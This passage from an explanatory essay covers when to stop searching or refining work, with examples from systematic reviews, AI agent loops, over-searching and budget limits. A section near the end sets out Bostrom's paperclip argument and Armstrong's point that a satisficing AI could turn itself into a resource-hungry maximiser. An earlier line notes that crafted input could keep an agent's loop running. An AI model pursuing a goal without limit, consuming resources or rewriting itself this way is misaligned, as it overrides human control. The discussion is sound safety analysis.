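The ranked version treats the latest records as a random sample. They should contain at least as many relevant records as a random sample would, so the test is cautious. The simulations support this, although Callaghan and Müller-Hansen didn't formally correct for running the test repeatedly.

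The saving is smallest when relevant records are rare. One of the reviews had 47 relevant records among 5,999. After the readers had found 45, the test had to rule out 3 more relevant records among the remaining 5,029, which would take reading about 3,200 of them at random without finding a relevant one.

Reviewers have been slow to adopt these tests. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that in the worst 5 per cent of the earlier simulations, the 50-in-a-row rule had found at most 53 per cent of the relevant records. They ask that any rule state a target recall and a level of confidence, and that it not depend on a setting that reviewers could choose well only if they already knew the answer. The Cochrane handbook, the main guide for medical reviews,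 did not recommend stopping early. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, 57 of 96 reviews that let software exclude records didn't state their stopping rule.

#### When AI agents do the reading

If language models screen the records and people review only the ones that pass, the people learn how many of the passed records are good but nothing about the rest. Chang and Zhang describe a hypothetical conference with 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers together pass 200, and human experts accept 120 of those. Of the 120, each AI reviewer found 30 that the other two missed, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found 12.

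Among the papers that the third reviewer missed, the first two each found 30 that the other didn't, and both found another 6. The capture–recapture estimate is therefore that all three missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, which means the conference has found at most 120 of 270, or 44 per cent. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30, because each of the first three found 30 papers that nobody else did, and a fourth can't be expected to find more.

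The alternative is an audit, in which experts read a random sample of the 800 papers that no reviewer passed. By reading 192, they could estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95 per cent confidence. The audit doesn't require any assumption about how alike the reviewers are, and its size doesn't grow with the number of reviewers. But it would take nearly all of the 200 further expert reviews available to the conference. If the conference added a fourth reviewer instead, experts would have to read only the new papers that reviewer passed.

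The officer could audit an agent in the same way. If it rejects 800 letters from residents as irrelevant, and she reads 100 of them at random and finds nothing relevant, she can be 95 per cent confident that the 800 contain no more than 22 relevant letters. If 22 is too many, she reads more. She can't do this for flood schemes, because there is no complete list of possible schemes to sample from.

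### Omissions that no count reveals

These estimates miss any option that none of the searchers would think of. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* states that its estimates cover what its own sampling process has not yet drawn, and the same limit applies when two people compare lists. Suppose the officer, her colleague and the agent all assume that the houses will stay where they are. None of them will list buying the ten lowest houses and letting that ground flood, and the estimate will still be three missing options. The council can improve its chances of finding such options by choosing a second searcher who is likely to start from different assumptions, such as a farmer or an insurer.

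The estimates also don't measure how good the missing options are. The three missing ones could all be variations on a wall, or they could include the scheme the council ought to build. If most of the options that only the colleague found are minor, the officer has some reason to expect that most of the ones neither of them found are minor too, but a single exception could be worth more than everything on both lists.

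Finally, a report can be wrong even if the search behind it was complete. The officer may have all 32 options and every relevant document in the archive, and still compare the wall in a mild storm with the basin in a severe one. A second search would confirm that her material was complete, but someone has to read her argument to find the mistake.

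## Recognising and ending work that no longer improves

By comparing lists, the officer can tell when another search probably isn't worth making, but work often continues after that point. An agent may run all night on a task it can't complete, and an officer may spend a week rewriting a chapter and make it worse. How to end such work depends on why it has stopped improving, which the record of the work usually shows.

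| What is happening | What the record shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A loop, in which the worker repeats itself | The same actions, results or errors keep coming back | End the repetition and try another method |
| A search for something that doesn't exist | New places and new wording each time, with nothing relevant in any of them | Report that the thing was not found |
| Refinement that has stopped helping | The text changes every round, but readers don't prefer the new version | Go back to the best version and stop |

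In an invented example, the officer's agent has spent twenty actions on how high the river rose in the 1894 flood. If it sent the same query to the same archive each time, a different query might find the figure at once. If it searched the archive, old newspapers and the railway company's records, perhaps nobody wrote the figure down. If it found the figure on the third action and has been rewriting the paragraph about it since, it should keep the version that reads best.

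### Loops with no reliable exit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for loops that might never end in 6,549 public repositories of AI agent projects. Their scanner maps which parts of a program can trigger which others, without running it. It looks for cycles that repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the agent's record, and checks whether any limit covers the whole cycle. It found 340 candidates, which a language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

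The code allows an endless loop in these 68 places, but the study doesn't show how often one occurred. The affected projects make up less than 1 per cent of the repositories, but the true number is higher. When the researchers checked alerts from two other methods, they confirmed seven failures that the scanner had missed. The scanner also can't detect an agent that keeps choosing pointless actions, because that behaviour isn't visible in the code.

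One of the 68 was in a customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA. The program calls a model and continues only when the model returns a tool request or usable text. If the reply is empty, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit the number of attempts, and each one lengthens the record the model has to read, so each call costs more than the last.

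A loop that retries until the model gives a usable reply may never end, because the attempts aren't independent. Whatever made the first reply empty, such as a document the model can't process, is usually still there on the second attempt, and the chance of success may be zero. Ten failures in a row would happen only about six times in a million if each attempt had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, but a developer can't rely on that calculation here. The loop needs a limit that the model's output can't change, such as a counter or a clock. Hou and colleagues add that an outsider could deliberately keep an unbounded loop running by writing a request or document that triggers it.

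The most common failures were unlimited retries (17 of the 68), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). Frameworks for building agents already offer limits, but developers leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, a ten-turn cap on one agent achieves little if a checking program restarts that agent every time it rejects the result.

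Systems with several agents also have trouble passing on the signal to stop. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a developer whose program kept running after the receiving agent had stopped. Another developer's chain of agents stopped after the first one.

Limits on attempts can also fail if returning work resets them. Suppose one agent prices the flood schemes and another compares them, and each has three attempts. If the second finds a price missing, it sends the work back, and the system gives both agents three new attempts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Bounded Loops* that two agents could return work to each other for ever without either running out of attempts. They prove that the process must end if a single limit covers all the returns in the project. With two returns allowed, the agents can make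 at most (2 + 1) × (3 + 3) = 18 attempts, which the officer can calculate before she authorises the run.

### Signs of a loop during a run

A fixed limit ends a loop eventually, but recognising the loop earlier saves money. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give formal definitions of three faults in stopping:

- **Step loop.** Take any group of consecutive steps and the group of the same length that follows it. The agent is looping if the second group repeats the first in meaning, without visible progress.
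- **Termination miss.** The agent has produced its final answer and then continues to reason or use tools.
- **Premature termination.** The agent's last output doesn't meet the end conditions in its instructions.

Suppose the officer's agent searches for "flood wall cost", opens a price list, searches for "price of flood wall" and opens the same list. A program that looks for identical actions would miss this repetition because the wording of the search changed. A language model applying the definition of a step loop compares the purpose, action and result of each pair of steps, so it should recognise the repetition. But the definition covers only groups of steps that directly follow each other. If an agent returned to a broken archive every twenty steps and did useful work in between, the model would probably not flag it. Counting the calls to each source would detect that case.

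Bi and colleagues tested their system on 303 recorded runs in which they had planted one of ten types of fault. It named the right type in 42 to 46 per cent of runs, compared with 18 to 21 per cent for a single language model that read the whole record at once. The system therefore misses too much to be the only safeguard, but an operator could use its alerts to decide which runs a person should look at.

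It is hard to pin down how often agents repeat themselves or stop early. The best-known source is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which introduced a list of failure types called MAST. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. These include repeated steps, failure to recognise when to stop, and premature termination. *Maat* (2026), a paper on supervising groups of agents, omits the frequency of each type because the percentages had changed between revisions. Anyone who quotes a MAST percentage should say which version it comes from.

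*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST list of failures to runs of its own agents, which investigate faults in computer systems. It reports 15.7 per cent for repeated steps, 12.4 per cent for failing to recognise the end and 6.2 per cent for stopping too early. Together, the first two, which are ways of going on too long, were more than four times as common as stopping too early. The percentages are probably shares of all recorded failures rather than of runs, since the paper also found repeated steps in well over half of one model's runs.

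That model, Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps in 71 per cent of its successful runs and 59 per cent of its failed ones, so repetition alone is a poor reason to end a run. An agent may sensibly reread a file after changing it, or retry a website an hour after finding it down. A better sign is a series of repeated steps that produce nothing new. The harness could check each result for new information and step in after several results without any, much like the rule that removed the search tools after five useless results.

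### Searching for something that does not exist

An agent may keep trying new approaches and still get nowhere because there is no answer to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied this with 1,188 questions, about half of which had no answer. Some asked about future events, some assumed something false, such as that tigers lay eggs, and some left out necessary information. The right response to these was to say that the question couldn't be answered or to ask for the missing information.

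Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool. With search, the average share of answerable questions they got right rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they held back from answering fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

The average loss overstates the decline for most models. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the drop, with its score falling from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight fell from about 53 to 50 per cent on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Searching therefore had little effect on most models' ability to recognise an unanswerable question, which was already poor.

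Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and levelled off at about seven. As the limit rose, the model correctly declined to answer less and less often, and the cost of each correct response kept rising.

How often the models declined to answer an unanswerable question depended heavily on what their searches returned. They declined only 16 to 20 per cent of the time when every document retrieved seemed to support some answer, compared with 89 to 99 per cent when every document pointed to the lack of one. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents found pointed to the lack of an answer, because people mostly write down what they know, and an archive is unlikely to contain a page saying that nobody measured the flood of 1894.

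Xie and colleagues also told six of the models that declining to answer was acceptable. Those models then declined 60.2 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.2 per cent, while their accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 71.4 to 69.9 per cent. That change is worthwhile for a report, because a missing answer is better than a guess. The officer can get the same effect by stating in her standard that "not found", with a list of the places searched, is an acceptable result.

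She still has to decide how many archives to search before stopping. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody recorded the level and, if so, a 40 per cent chance that any one archive has the record. The table shows how her estimates should change with each archive she searches without finding it.

| Empty archives so far | Chance that the record exists | Chance that the next archive has it |
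|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 24% |
| 1 | 47% | 19% |
| 3 | 24% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% |

After three empty archives, a fourth is worth searching only if the figure is worth at least ten times the effort of the search. After five, the figure must be worth about 24 times the effort. The calculation assumes that each archive is a separate chance of finding the figure. Five differently worded searches of one archive are closer to a single chance, so an agent that only rewords its query learns much less from its failures than the table implies.

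### Refinement that has stopped helping

When the worker is improving a draft, each round produces something, so it's harder to see that the work has stopped improving. In the web design runs by Anthropic's engineer, one agent revised a page in response to another's criticism for 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run took up to four hours. The critic's scores rose and then levelled off, although there was still room for improvement. The designs tended to become more complicated. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last.

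One run might seem to be an argument against ever stopping, because the agent replaced its whole design after nine rounds. The engineer had asked for a website for a Dutch art museum, and by the ninth round the agent had a polished, dark, fairly predictable page. In the tenth it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional room with pictures on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.

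The engineer picked this example because it was striking, and the article doesn't report how many runs reached a tenth round without such a leap. The agent had instructions to choose after each review between refining its current design and trying a completely different one. The leap came from starting again, so it doesn't show that a tenth round of refining would have achieved much. An officer whose draft has stalled could likewise try one fresh outline before she gives up.

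#### How patient to be

A patience rule ends the work after a set number of consecutive rounds without a real gain. If each round has a 20 per cent chance of a real gain, whatever happened before, the chance that the first three rounds all bring no gain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. A rule that stops after three such rounds would therefore end the work before its first gain about half the time.

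| Stop after | Chance of stopping before the first gain | Gains on average | Rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 empty rounds | 51% | 1.0 | 5 |
| 5 empty rounds | 33% | 2.1 | 10 |
| 10 empty rounds | 11% | 8.3 | 42 |

The officer needs a patience rule because she doesn't know whether the gains have run out. If they have, a patience of ten wastes seven more rounds than a patience of three. If she knew that the chance would stay at 20 per cent, she wouldn't need the rule, because every round would be worth as much as the last.

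Suppose each gain adds 10 points and each round subtracts 1. While gains remain, a patience of ten earns about 42 points on average and a patience of three about 5. When no gains remain, a patience of ten loses 10 points and a patience of three loses 3. Ten is therefore better if the chance that gains remain is above about 16 per cent. This calculation favours long patience too much, because it assumes that gains never run out once they exist. In real drafting they become smaller and rarer, so a patience of four or five is probably better. The officer should be more patient when a late discovery could change the choice of scheme, and less patient when only the wording is left to change.

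#### Keeping the best version

A patience rule is safe only if the officer can go back to an earlier draft. Extra rounds take time, but they can't make the report worse if she saves every version and hands in the best. If she hands in the last one instead, each extra round might damage a good draft.

Each new version should therefore be compared with the best so far. Suppose three successive drafts have true scores of 80, 74 and 77. Comparing the third with the second would show a gain and restart the count of empty rounds, even though the third is still worse than the first and should count as the second empty round in a row.

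The officer's scores are estimates, so even if ten versions were equally good, one would score highest by luck and the later ones would seem worse. She can ask a colleague to read her two or three favourites in random order, without telling him which came last.

When several agents revise their answers after reading each other's, the coordinator can stop once they agree, but the first agreement may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three agents working on a problem whose answer is 13. They answer 17, 17 and 13 in one round, then 13, 17 and 13 after reading each other's reasoning, so the majority answer changes from 17 to 13. The paper's system therefore accepts an agreement only after it has held over successive rounds.

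The number of rounds needed also varied with the difficulty of the task. Agents converged after an average of 2.0 rounds for school arithmetic and 4.1 for competition mathematics, so a fixed limit of three would waste effort on the arithmetic and stop work on many of the competition problems too early. The benefit of seeing the others' answers also depends on the agent. On the competition problems, it raised a small model's accuracy from 3 to 54 per cent and a much stronger model's from 70 to 72. These tasks have a single right answer, unlike much open-ended work, and three agents that agree on the basin in two successive rounds may all have missed the same thing.

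### An agent that is never certain it has finished

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different way in which work might never end in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips, which seems to have an obvious end. His argument runs as follows:

1. The AI counts a million paperclips, but its sensors and memory could be wrong, so it can't be completely certain of the count.
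2. Making more paperclips, or counting again, would make success slightly more likely.
3. Nothing except success matters to the AI, so even a tiny increase in the chance of success is worth any amount of effort and material.
4. The AI therefore never stops.

Asking an AI to make a number of paperclips within a narrow range would prevent it from making extra ones, but it could still use unlimited resources to count and inspect the ones it made.

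The AI in this argument has a modest goal but maximises its chance of reaching it, whereas Simon's rule also limits the search. A council can make the same mistake by wording a task as "make as sure as you can that no landowner objects", which has no end point, instead of "get a written answer from every landowner", which has one.

In a 2011 essay, *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that letting the AI accept any plan it expects to be good enough wouldn't make it safe. Even if the AI only needed a plan with a 99 per cent chance of success, turning itself into a maximiser would be an effective way to reach that threshold, and nothing in the rule forbids it. The rule permits modest plans too, and the AI might think of one of those first. But the result would then depend on the order in which it considers its options, as Simon said of his own rule,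 and that order isn't much of a safeguard for a powerful system.

Another repair is to penalise effort. Suppose success is worth 1, the first count leaves a one in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed shortfall, and each recount cuts the remaining chance by nine-tenths. The first recount is then worth 0.0009 and the second 0.00009. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0005, the AI makes one and stops. With no penalty, it continues for ever. But the penalty has to cover everything that people care about, since an AI penalised for using electricity but not land would still waste land. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein explored penalising the AI's overall effect on the world. It is difficult to define that effect so that the penalty prevents side effects without also preventing the intended result.

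Jessica Taylor proposed a third repair, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts with the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. An action that the person would take once in a million times is then picked at most once in 100,000. This limits the risk of an extreme plan, but the protection weakens over a long series of choices, and somebody has to supply the trusted source.

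All of this concerns an AI that calculates probabilities and acts to raise them, and current agents don't obviously work that way. The small models that kept using a broken search tool, for example, didn't seem to be doing it to become more certain. An agent that acts after giving its final answer might look like Bostrom's AI, but Bi and colleagues' definition describes the behaviour without explaining its cause. Whatever the cause, an overseer should say how much checking is enough, such as one independent recalculation of each total.

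### Budget limits and unfinished work

If every other rule fails, a budget limit still ends the work. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) proves this for an agent with separate budgets for tool calls and text, assuming every round uses a minimum amount of at least one budget. With 20 tool calls, 30,000 tokens (the units in which models read and write text) and a minimum of one call or 1,000 tokens a round, the agent can run for at most 50 rounds. If some rounds, such as retries, didn't count against either budget, the guarantee would no longer hold.

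A limit may also be written down but not enforced. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six such cases in their own work. The officer can test her limit by giving the agent a task that can't succeed, with a budget of five actions, and checking that it stops at five.

A budget limit ends good work as readily as bad, so whoever sets it should put it well above what the task normally needs. If most runs end at the limit, either the task is too large or the other stopping rules aren't working. Raising the limit won't show which, and some agents use whatever budget they're given.

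The run should also leave something usable behind. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness sets aside part of the budget for a written handover, so that the agent can't spend everything on the work itself. If the officer gives her agent 40 actions, for example, the harness could end the research after 36 and keep four for the handover. The handover should contain:

- the best version so far, marked as unfinished
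- the council's minimums that it meets and those it doesn't
- what the agent tried for each missing item, including the searches that found nothing
- the next step the agent would have taken, with its likely cost
- the reason the run ended, as recorded by the harness

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, work is marked "done" only after a check that the worker can't alter. The council could apply the same rule to its officer. If some landowners haven't answered by the budget meeting, she should submit the draft with "unfinished" on the cover. The councillors can then vote on the basin anyway, pay for another week, or make the scheme conditional on the missing answers.
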